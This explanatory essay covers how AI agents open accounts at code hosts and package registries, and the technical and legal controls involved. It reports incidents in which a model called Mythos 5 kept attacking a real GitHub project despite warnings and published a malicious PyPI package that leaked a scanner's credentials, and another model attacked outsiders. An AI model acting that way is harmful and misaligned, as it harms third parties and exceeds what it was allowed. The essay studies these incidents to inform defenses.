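The timing of a reminder also matters. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. It never stopped without a reminder.

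The AISI case was similar. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the record. When Anthropic's researchers edited the model's notes to warn that real people could be harmed, the figure fell to 13%. But once the attack was under way, the model gave it up only 2% of the time, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

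Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in AISI's follow-up, the model continued after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the exercise. It often agreed that continuing would cause harm.

These results suggest that a registry should put a notice on the registration form and repeat it just before the first upload, since an agent may have forgotten or dismissed it by then. Nobody seems to have tested this on a live signup page. In the PyPI reruns, the decisive line appeared in the output of the agent's own tools, which it may trust more than text on a website. Developers also tell agents to distrust web pages, although they are mainly concerned about purported grants of permission, not requests to stop.

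Notices could also become unreliable. People who build security exercises copy real sites as closely as they can. If they also copied a registry's notice, agents would see "this site is live" on sites that weren't, and would have good reason to ignore such notices.

A notice helps only when the agent's principal wouldn't want the harm and the agent takes that into account, so it won't stop a spammer who has told his agent to ignore it. A CAPTCHA doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions, but it stops working once the agent can solve it.

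An agent that obeys a notice also needs an alternative, such as a way to end the task. In another of the July incidents, an unreleased Anthropic model attacked outsiders after its intended target went offline. When researchers changed its instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task every time within four turns of losing the target. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the command for quitting didn't work.

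Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that an exercise has a solution and to state its limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, but the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false. The sailor could likewise tell her agent not to open any accounts without asking her.

### Checks after signup

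In July Anthropic said the package was available on PyPI for roughly an hour. In September it said 90 minutes, then corrected this to less than an hour. Hakan found in PyPI's public log that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes. Quarantine stops people from installing a package while an administrator decides whether to delete it.

Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic security systems with the removal. But Hakan links to his own story in the newspaper *Der Standard*, and according to its title, a man from Vienna stopped the software. Both could be true if somebody reported the package and PyPI's systems acted on the report. Either way, PyPI didn't need to know whether a person or an agent had uploaded the package, because the code was enough evidence to remove it.

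The log shows 19 downloads that day through pip, Python's standard installer. Anthropic counted 15 systems, which is consistent with the log if some systems downloaded more than one of the three versions the model published. Hakan compares this with mlflow, a popular package with a similar name, which had 778,243 downloads on the same day. He supposes that 1% of those had gone to the malicious package, which would have meant nearly 7,800 downloads over a full day or, at an even rate, about 97 in 18 minutes and 324 in an hour. The 1% is only a guess, but the example shows how many downloads a quick removal can prevent when people want the package.

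Quick removal depends on somebody examining new packages. Security companies do much of this work by installing the packages in isolated environments and watching what they do. Anthropic believes all 15 affected systems were scanners of this kind, so the package may never have reached an ordinary user.

The only known victim was therefore one of the companies checking for malware. Its scanner ran the package as intended, but the environment contained credentials that worked on the company's live systems. A scanner has to run dangerous code to see what it does, so its environment should contain nothing useful to an attacker. The model apparently found nothing it could use on the other 14 systems.

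PyPI's other controls did less to stop the model. PyPI blocks known disposable email domains, but such a list is always incomplete, and the model needed only one address at an unlisted domain. A longer list also turns away agents doing honest work, as the earlier Codeberg case showed.

PyPI requires a second factor before an upload, so the model presumably set one up, although Anthropic's reports don't mention it. But a second factor only protects an account from being stolen, so it doesn't prevent misuse by whoever opened the account.

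The confirmed address did not help identify who was responsible, because a warning sent to it would have reached a disposable mailbox that no person was reading. PyPI learned whose agent it was only because Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts and told the registry.

Anthropic has since started testing for this kind of behaviour. The system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's test results, has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

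A registry could also limit what a new account can do in its first days, for instance by holding its first package for a day while scanners examine it. After its first upload, Mythos 5 had about a quarter of its run left, or between 2.6 and 8.8 hours if the actions were evenly spaced. A one-day hold would have lasted longer than the rest of that run, though an agent that ran for weeks could wait for the hold to end.

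A hold might have changed very little here, because the scanners would still have installed the package and one would still have leaked its credentials. It would mainly protect ordinary users from a package they wanted to install. The sailor would hardly mind if her tide calculations appeared a day late, and the hold would apply only to new accounts, so an established maintainer could still release an urgent security fix without waiting.

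## 2024 to 2026: proposals to prove that a person stands behind an agent

PyPI could remove the malicious package without knowing whose agent had uploaded it, but it couldn't stop the same person from sending another agent. From 2024, researchers and companies proposed checking whether a real person stands behind a request, rather than whether a human is at the keyboard. The sailor's agent could pass such a check while she was away, but a spammer would run out of people to stand behind his accounts.

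### One credential per person

A personhood credential digitally proves that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argued for it on the grounds that AI can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

The proposal requires an issuer, such as a government or a charity, to give each person at most one credential. It also requires that the holder be untraceable from one service to another, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

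Suppose the sailor's government offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. Her phone creates a private key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key. The issuer checks that nobody has already used her tax number to get a credential, marks the number as used, and adds her public key to a list of valid keys. It doesn't need to record which key is hers.

Other issuers could scan a fingerprint or an iris, or let existing members vouch for newcomers. Vouching is better evidence that someone exists than that she hasn't already enrolled, since a person with several separate circles of friends might collect several credentials.

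When she signs up at a code host, her phone proves that she has a private key matching one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof because the host learns only that the statement is true.

She could repeat that proof endlessly, so the host also needs a way to count each person's signups. Her phone combines her secret with the host's name to compute a string called a nullifier. The string is the same every time she uses that host, so the host can recognise a second signup. At PyPI she would have a different string, and nobody could work back from either string to her credential or tell that both were hers.

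### A limit of three accounts

Adler and colleagues give the example of a site that allows each person three accounts. An attacker who has bought 100 credentials can open

100 × 3 = 300 accounts

there, however many mailboxes, phone numbers or agents he has. If the site accepts three issuers and applies the limit to each credential, someone who enrols with all three can open nine accounts. Adler and colleagues consider a small multiple like this a reasonable price for giving people a choice of issuer. A site can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each require residence.

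The site must then close the attacker's accounts. It could give each person's three accounts the same pseudonym, so that it can find and close them together. Adler and colleagues also allow for accounts that the site can't link. For instance, the phone could include a number from one to three when it calculates the pseudonym, which would give each account a different one. This helps someone who wants to keep her political and professional accounts apart, but it also makes an attacker's other accounts harder to find.

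Suppose the site has a 30% chance of catching each of his accounts, independently of the others. If it can't link the accounts, he keeps about 210 of the 300. If it can link the three accounts that share a credential, and closes all three when it catches one, he keeps them only when the site catches none of them. The probability of that is 0.7³, or 0.343, so he keeps about 103 accounts.

He can't replace the lost accounts as easily as he could replace a mailbox, but he can use the same credentials at other sites. Nullifiers at different sites are unrelated, so a ban at one doesn't affect the others. At 20 sites with the same limit, he can open 6,000 accounts with 100 credentials. If he paid $30 for each credential, an account would cost him $10 at one site but 50 cents across all 20. With delegated signup through Stripe, someone could see that all these accounts have one owner, but here the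 privacy guarantee prevents that.

A required credential could also stop some agents that need only one account. Mythos 5 couldn't have enrolled in person, so a registry with this requirement would probably have kept it out unless it had found somebody else's credential on a computer it entered. The agent that invented several supporters on GitHub would have needed a credential for each supporter, or at least one for every three. But the requirement would also turn away honest newcomers who hadn't enrolled.

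### World ID

The best-known system in use is World ID, from the project formerly called Worldcoin. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises, and the resulting credential stays on that person's phone. According to Biometric Update's *World raises $52.5M as investors back proof-of-human infrastructure for AI*, more than 39 million people had joined by July 2026, and Orbs had verified nearly 18 million of them across 160 countries. The network had processed more than 475 million proofs in the three years since its launch, or about 26 per verified person.

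These figures appear to come from World itself. Eighteen million people is about 0.2% of the world's population. The number seems to have stalled, since Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* had already reported 18 million in April. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports 450 million users, but that is probably the number of proofs rather than people.

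*Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (Axios, 2026) reports that World has struggled to enrol ordinary internet users and has looked for demand among businesses instead, with partners such as Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder. World plans to charge apps for each check and keep the credential free for users. In October it added tools for banks, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

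World also offers checks based on an official ID or a selfie, which give a site less assurance than the iris scan. Adler and colleagues had warned that AI was getting better at faking selfie checks.

### Lending a credential to an agent

Adler and colleagues proposed that an AI assistant could use its owner's credential to show that it acts for a real person, without revealing who that person is. World released a beta version of this, called AgentKit, in March 2026. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, remarks that a company founded to protect people from bots was now helping bots use a person's proof of being human.

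Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that World has since opened the tool to users of coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The owner connects her World ID, creates an API key and links the agent. World doesn't seem to have published how many agents have such a proof. The Shopify integration announced in April was only a test.

Suppose a host allows one free account per person and the sailor runs five agents. All five rely on the same credential, so the host sees the same pseudonym each time and opens only one account, however much money the sailor has. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer argues that charging agents money can't produce this result, because agents with enough money could buy all the tickets to a concert.

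The proof doesn't show that the sailor is present. She may have linked the agent weeks ago and be asleep when it signs up. In The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce*, the product chief of World's developer compares this to a power of attorney. But a World ID shows only that a person granted the authority, without naming her as a power of attorney would. World has demonstrated a selfie check for authorizing an agent's actions, which would at least require her to be present for the important ones.

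A site that wants only human users has a harder problem, because someone can pass the check herself and then hand her account to an agent. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the site may not notice unless the account is active at all hours. They also predict "authentication farms", where people verify one account after another and pass them to AI, wherever a site doesn't limit the number of accounts per person. A limit doesn't prevent this, but the farm then needs many more people.

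A personhood credential also doesn't give the site anyone to contact. In the matplotlib case, it could have let GitHub stop the operator from returning under a new name, but Shambaugh still wouldn't have known whom to ask to shut the agent down.

### Identifying the agent

A site may also want to know about the agent itself, such as whether it has caused trouble there before. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one session with one user. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as the company running the system, its test results and any past incidents. They suggest that a site could let an agent skip the CAPTCHA if it shows its ID, which the site could then use to track abuse.

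Ordinary web encryption protects against an attacker altering an ID on its way to the site, and a digital signature protects against him inventing one in a reputable company's name. He might also attach a genuine ID to his own agent. To prevent this, the ID has to be tied to the messages sent by the particular agent it identifies. This would give a site finer control than signed agent requests, which identify only the operator.

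Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly for agents that move money or contact people. Sites could slow down agents without an ID but should still let them in. They would include the user's identity only when the stakes are high. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also treats when to include it as an open question. *AICID* (2026), a prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, links every agent to a human operator and gives it a public profile. That suits research, where authors sign their work, but the sailor might not want her name attached to every agent she runs.

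### What a delegation token contains

An agent's ID doesn't show that anybody asked it to open an account. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that she has permitted what it is trying to do. They build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. Under their scheme, the sailor's agent might carry a token like this:

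| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | This run of her coding agent, and the company that makes it |
| Principal | Her account with a company that can vouch for her |
| Scope | Open one free hosting account and publish the tide page, without spending money |
| Expiry | Midnight tonight |
| Signature | Lets the host check that nobody has changed the other parts |

The principal could be identified by an email account or a stronger form of identity, and South and colleagues suggest combining this with a personhood credential. A host could use the token to distinguish a signup the principal had authorized from one the agent had decided on by itself.

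An instruction such as "put this online" still has to be turned into a precise scope. South and colleagues propose translating such instructions into rules that people can audit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received, but that choosing the scope may depend on a model. If the model wrongly decides that the sailor wants a paid domain, the permission will carry a valid signature even though she never meant to give it.

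A token stops working when it expires, but the sailor may want to cancel it sooner. Cancelling works only if the host asks the issuer whether the token is still valid or receives a notice that it isn't. *HDP Agentic Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, avoids such lookups by letting anyone verify a chain of delegations offline. However, a host that checks only offline can't learn that the sailor has cancelled the token.

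A short token lifetime limits the damage from theft. A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day token.

Cancelling gets more complicated when agents share work. Suppose the sailor and the harbour master have both authorized the same weather agent. If she withdraws, it should keep working for him. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a design called VERA, which removes only her authorization and keeps the agent's access as long as another independent authorization remains. Neither method undoes what an agent has already done, so an account it opened yesterday stays open until somebody closes it.

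### Standards in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out what an agent's identity should consist of. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke the agent's keys. It received more than 600 responses.

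NIST then explained its thinking in two blog posts, the first of which was Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026). According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warns against giving an agent its user's own login details, because nobody can tell which of them acted. It also warns that people who are constantly asked for approval start approving requests without reading them. Both warnings apply to the sailor, but most of the standards NIST points to are for businesses, and NIST considers the work on telling consumers from their agents to be at an early stage.

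The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. It should also leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide. It has finished one related project, guidelines for protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, which it announced in September (NIST, 2026).

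Industry groups have concentrated on logins and payments. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, has a working group on how users delegate actions to agents, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Members from Mastercard and Visa lead the alliance's work on purchases by agents. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists three payment or checkout protocols for agents: one from Google, one from OpenAI and Stripe, and one from Visa. Opening an account has received less attention, although a payment protocol that identifies the customer could also help with account opening.

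In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Beyer argues that existing identity systems keep no lasting record of the human who authorized an agent. Anyone can submit such a draft, so its publication doesn't mean the organisation supports it.

### Exclusion, anonymity and the power of issuers

According to Adler and colleagues, about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may find a credential particularly hard to get or keep. They say a site can accept several issuers, including ones that don't require papers, and can require a credential only for extra features.

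An iris scan doesn't require identity documents, but the person must be able to reach an Orb, and World plans to shrink in most of its markets and focus on five countries. If a site makes the credential optional, people without one can still use the ordinary signup page, but so can attackers. A site therefore can't get the full benefit of a per-person limit without excluding some people.

Defenders of anonymity worry about people who need to speak without their government or employer knowing. The cryptography addresses part of this worry well, because using the credential doesn't reveal who the holder is. However, a site can still track the holder through their browser, and people who don't trust the mathematics may keep quiet anyway. Readers may also start to dismiss anyone who posts without a credential. Adler and colleagues' best reply is that without credentials, services overwhelmed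 by fake users could start demanding passports, which may be worse.

Even an issuer that can't track its users could refuse credentials to dissidents or secretly create extra ones for itself. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open code and competing issuers, but sites decide which issuers to accept and could all choose the same one. Regulators in Spain, Kenya, Brazil and elsewhere have already resisted World's iris scans. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World's developer. The paper discloses this connection and says it doesn't endorse any particular system.

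### Sold credentials and undeclared agents

People will sell or rent out their credentials if the price is high enough. Adler and colleagues argue that limiting each person to one credential makes credentials scarce and gives holders a reason to keep them, since a seller may lose access to services that require one. The sailor, for example, would lose access to her code host. This risk is less of a deterrent for someone who hardly uses the internet. World has also offered cryptocurrency to people who enrol, and some of them may have wanted only the money.

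Losing a credential through coercion is worse for the victim than having an ordinary account stolen. If an employer or relative takes a woman's credential and misuses it, the site bars her, and she can't sign up again with another email address.

Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. But if a renewed credential comes with a new secret, it produces new nullifiers, so the site would treat a banned person as a newcomer. To keep bans in force, the issuer would have to carry something over from the old credential without making people traceable.

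Some people will never declare that they use an agent. Adler and colleagues borrow an argument from economics that if people with good intentions have their agents verified, sites will become suspicious of unverified ones. This assumes that verification is easy to get and that sites reward it. At present, sites may refuse to let a declared agent sign up, and an agent may lack a credential only because its user lives far from an Orb.

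Agent IDs and delegation tokens can't identify an agent whose owner leaves them out, so a site then has to rely on its risk score. Requiring a personhood credential still limits how many accounts that owner can open, because the limit applies to each person whether or not they use an agent.

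## Who answers for an account an agent opened

An agent can sign up without giving its owner's name, but it normally has to accept the service's terms, which state who may open an account and who is responsible for it afterwards.

### What the terms require

GitHub and the Python Software Foundation both forbid automated registration. npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, has different rules.

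| Service | Who may register | Machine accounts | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Only a human | One free account, which a human must set up | The holder, for all activity under the account |
| PyPI | Only a human | Possibly, if older than upload tokens and organisation accounts | The same as at GitHub |
| npm | Anyone aged 13 or over with a valid email address | No rule | The holder, even for actions she didn't authorize |

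npm (2022) forbids automated use of its website but doesn't say that applicants must be human. They can also create an account through npm's command-line tool, which the ban doesn't mention. An agent that signed up there might break no rule, as long as it didn't get round a security restriction, which npm also forbids. npm (2026) refers to separate acceptable use policies as well, and these may be stricter.

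Among the hosts, Cloudflare requires a person to accept its terms for a signup through Stripe but not for a temporary account.

Suppose an agent opens an npm account in the name of the sailor, who has never heard of the company, and she finds out three weeks later. Under npm's terms, the account holder is responsible for everything anyone does with the account until she closes it or tells npm that the account's security has failed. The sailor would be responsible for everything done with the account in those three weeks, and npm limits its own liability to $50. But the terms bind her only if she has a contract with npm.

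### When an agent clicks "I agree"

Two American laws allow software to form contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. The drafters were thinking of software such as a shop's automatic reordering system, but the definition easily covers a coding agent.

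Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the resulting terms. A signup page is also an electronic agent, so the section applies when the sailor's agent clicks "I agree". She can't escape the contract merely because she was making dinner and nobody read the terms.

Section 14 does not settle whose contract it is. Section 9 attributes an electronic act to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the host can prove this in any way, for instance by showing that the agent used that person's secure login. Similarly, under E-SIGN, a court can't reject a contract solely because a program helped to form it, provided the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

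In their official comments, UETA's drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool and held its user responsible for the results. They assumed that such programs would follow preset instructions. But they foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

Suppose the sailor says "put this online" and her agent commits her to a year of hosting for $240. If the agent is a tool, she owes the money, as if she had clicked the button herself. If a court instead applied the rules for human assistants, she would owe it only if she had authorized the purchase or had given the host reason to think she had. An instruction to put a page online might authorize a free account but not a year's subscription.

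Neither approach is entirely fair. The tool approach makes her pay for every mistake of a product she can't inspect, and the other leaves the host with an unpaid bill because of instructions it never saw. The tool approach seems more reasonable when she could easily have set a spending limit, and less so when she set one and the agent ignored it.

UETA's rule on mistakes doesn't much help a user whose own agent made the error. It sometimes lets an individual undo a transaction if she made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and that agent gave her no chance to correct it.

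If GitHub bans automated signup and offers accounts only to humans, one could argue that an agent's click isn't a valid acceptance of its terms. GitHub would probably reply that it wrote the ban for its own protection and can choose to overlook a breach, but that the sailor can't use her agent's breach to escape the other terms. GitHub's argument seems better, but it has little precedent to be tested against. In August 2026, Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, found little or no case law on how to assign responsibility for AI agents.

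### Applying the rules to the three cases

Responsibility is easy to assign when an agent opens an account on instructions. The sailor chose the host and told the agent to sign up, so the contract is hers under either approach. American courts generally hold people to terms they didn't read if the website displayed them clearly and the user plainly agreed. In her case, they would have to decide whether a notice that was clear to the agent was clear enough for her.

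When the agent signs up on its own initiative, the user's responsibility depends largely on what she does next. Under the ordinary law of agency, someone can adopt an unauthorized act afterwards, for example by knowingly keeping its benefits. If she learns about the hosting account and keeps using it, she'll find it hard to deny the contract. Cloudflare's claim link makes the decision to adopt the account explicit. If she never finds out, the host can point only to the broad task she gave the agent.

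If a wrongdoer runs the agent, he is bound by the contract, but the host has to find him before it can enforce anything. If he signed up under somebody else's name, that person normally wouldn't be bound because she didn't authorize the signup, though she may have to spend time proving this.

Terms of service also do little for outsiders. GitHub makes each user responsible for any harm from the content they post, but the user makes that promise to GitHub. A company that installs a malicious package would usually have to sue on other grounds, such as negligence, and show that the agent's operator failed to take reasonable care. The company whose credentials leaked in the Mythos 5 case would face the question of whether the operator took reasonable care, regardless of who counted as the PyPI account holder.

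### When getting past a barrier is unlawful

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. A company can also sue under the act if the violation cost it at least $5,000 within a year.

A signup page invites strangers, so visiting one hardly seems like hacking. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, thought the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably didn't apply to web pages open to everybody. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, but it didn't decide whether written terms could close the gate or only technical barriers could. If a CAPTCHA is a gate, an agent that solves it has arguably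 opened it in the intended way, though the host would say it meant to let only people through.

The $5,000 minimum keeps most single signups out of civil court. If each unwanted account costs a host five cents for a text message, the host would need 100,000 such accounts to reach the minimum. Staff time adds up faster, since fifty hours of investigation at $100 an hour would be enough.

Copyright law can also protect a CAPTCHA. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), a federal court in California considered RMG's software, which helped ticket brokers buy in bulk. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts tools for circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The court found that Ticketmaster was likely to win under this law, because its web pages were copyrighted and its CAPTCHA controlled access to some of them. It also thought Ticketmaster was likely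 to win on breach of contract, and ordered RMG to stop. But it refused to base the order on the CFAA, because Ticketmaster hadn't shown the required loss.

The ruling was preliminary and concerned a company that sold a tool for getting past the CAPTCHA. A host would have a weaker copyright claim against the sailor, because the signup form leads to an empty account that she will fill with her own work.

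Congress took a narrower approach in the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. It prohibits circumventing website controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce ticket limits or rules on the order of purchase, for public events at venues for more than 200 people. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the act in 2021, accusing three brokers of using hundreds of accounts in false names to exceed ticket limits. An agent could violate the act by opening a second account to exceed a ticket limit, but not by opening a hosting account, even if it passed an identical CAPTCHA.

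### Amazon and Perplexity

The main case on AI agents concerns people who already had accounts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop its agents from covertly entering the store and accused the company of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later.

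In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon. She found that they lacked Amazon's authorization, regardless of what users had permitted (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). Her order also stopped Perplexity from creating Amazon accounts for this purpose (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the lawyer Kieran McCarthy recalls calling her decision a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents.

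On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. Comet runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the page. On the evidence before the court, those servers never communicated with Amazon's directly.

Smith noted that the act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The assistant is neither, so he treated it as a tool and reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had used it to access Amazon's computers. He added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users guilty of helping Perplexity break in.

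He limited the ruling to this law and this evidence. A company might still exercise enough control over its agent that the company itself counts as entering the site, and it might be liable on other grounds, such as negligence. Amazon could also still regulate its customers through its terms.

Konnath (2026) reports in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

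Amazon then relied more on its terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Amazon blocked Muse, a Meta assistant, and told Muse's users that unauthorized agents violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with its own servers' activity. If those servers had more direct contact with Amazon's, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity.

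At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's employees might be viable. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) describes it as a claim about employees "doing the tinkering". In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

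### Whether an agent shares its user's permission

Perplexity bases its argument on the user's rights. A customer may look at her Amazon account, buy things, and use a browser that fills in her address. In Perplexity's view, the assistant does more of the same work and has no intention apart from hers. A company that can block her software can also protect its own revenue. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity complained that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

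The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union supported Perplexity's narrower reading of the hacking laws, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

Amazon replies that an outside application should identify itself and respect a business's decision not to deal with it, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also told the court that Comet's assistant acts autonomously, unlike an ordinary browser, and that Perplexity's servers direct it. A customer can accept a risk to her own account, but not to Amazon or its other customers.

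An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supports Amazon's position. Power had its users' permission to send messages through their Facebook accounts, but the court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but comes to the bank with a shotgun. The friend's permission doesn't oblige the bank to let him in. Smith distinguished the case partly because the court had assumed, without discussing it, that Power itself accessed Facebook's computers.

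Perplexity has the better argument about hacking law, at least when the agent does only what the user could do herself, because treating every unwelcome browser feature as hacking would make too many people criminals. But Amazon is more persuasive on contracts, since a customer who accepts a ban on agents has given up some of her freedom to use one.

Neither argument fits signup well. The sailor has no account yet, so she has no permission to share with her agent. She can say only that the host would have accepted her if she had filled in the form herself. Treating the agent as her tool might also make her the person who accessed the host's computers, although she hardly did so intentionally if she didn't know about the signup.

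### Rules on knowing the customer

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those on free trials. The companies would collect details such as a name, address, payment source, email address and phone number. The department had not issued a final rule a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. The identification requirement came from the other order, which he had signed in January 2021.

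If the sailor lived in Canada, an American host covered by such a rule would have to establish who she was, even if her agent filled in the form. That would give the host someone to contact and make it harder for a banned customer to return. If she lived in the United States, the host would only need to establish that she wasn't foreign. Either way, she could pass the check without knowing about the account, because an agent with access to her papers could submit them.

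The proposal covered companies that rent out computing resources. It probably would not have applied to the Mythos 5 upload, because PyPI stores packages but doesn't run them for the people who upload them.

The European Union's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, obliges member states to make domain name registries and registrars keep accurate records of each holder's name, email address and phone number, and have procedures for verifying those details. According to the directive's introductory text, they should verify at least one way to contact the holder. They must also answer requests for the data within 72 hours, and disclose it when the request is lawful and justified.

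If the agent bought a domain containing the harbour's name, this rule would help a victim of the page find the sailor, provided the registration details were hers. But a registrar could verify a mailbox that only the agent reads. The rule also wouldn't cover a page at Cloudflare's shared workers.dev address, because publishing there doesn't require registering a new domain. Neither identification rule requires anyone to check whether the customer asked for the account.

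### A human, a principal or a rule about conduct

A service could require a human at signup, as GitHub and the Python Software Foundation do. Kuro, the agent that failed to join Hacker News, also recommends leaving signup to a person. This policy works best against accounts that nobody asked for, since the sailor would have to learn about the account before it existed. It also makes the contract easier to enforce. But she loses the convenience she wanted from the agent, and a wrongdoer can still fill in the form himself and then hand the account to an agent. The service also has to detect agents that don't declare themselves.

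Another policy is to admit agents once someone has identified their principal. Cloudflare and Stripe built their delegated signup this way, and South and colleagues argued for tokens that show the principal and what she has authorized. NIST wants each agent to be traceable to whoever launched it. Amazon asks for part of this when it says agents should operate openly, though it also wants the right to refuse them.

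Identification works well for someone who asked for an account, and it makes a ban harder to evade. It is less suitable for people who lack documents or need anonymity, and a personhood credential that kept them anonymous would leave the service with nobody to sue. Unless the service also checks what the agent is authorized to do, an agent can use a genuine identity to open an account its principal never wanted.

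The remaining policy is to let agents in and regulate what accounts do. Anon comes close to this when it advises services to drop CAPTCHAs and limit repeated signups. Perplexity's case for letting users choose their own AI also fits this policy, since a site could then object to harmful conduct but not to the choice of software. GitHub already has rules against spam, fake accounts and automated starring, which makes a project look more popular than it is, alongside its human-only rule.

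Rules about conduct favor a careful agent over a careless person, and a service can enforce some of them without knowing who opened the account, as PyPI did with the malicious package. But the harm may happen before the service acts, and the person responsible can try again under another name.

A service can set different policies for different actions. A host could let any agent publish a page for an hour, identify the principal before selling her a domain, and ask her to approve a yearly subscription herself. The sailor's agent could then publish a draft while she made dinner, and she could make the decisions about her name and money after she had eaten.
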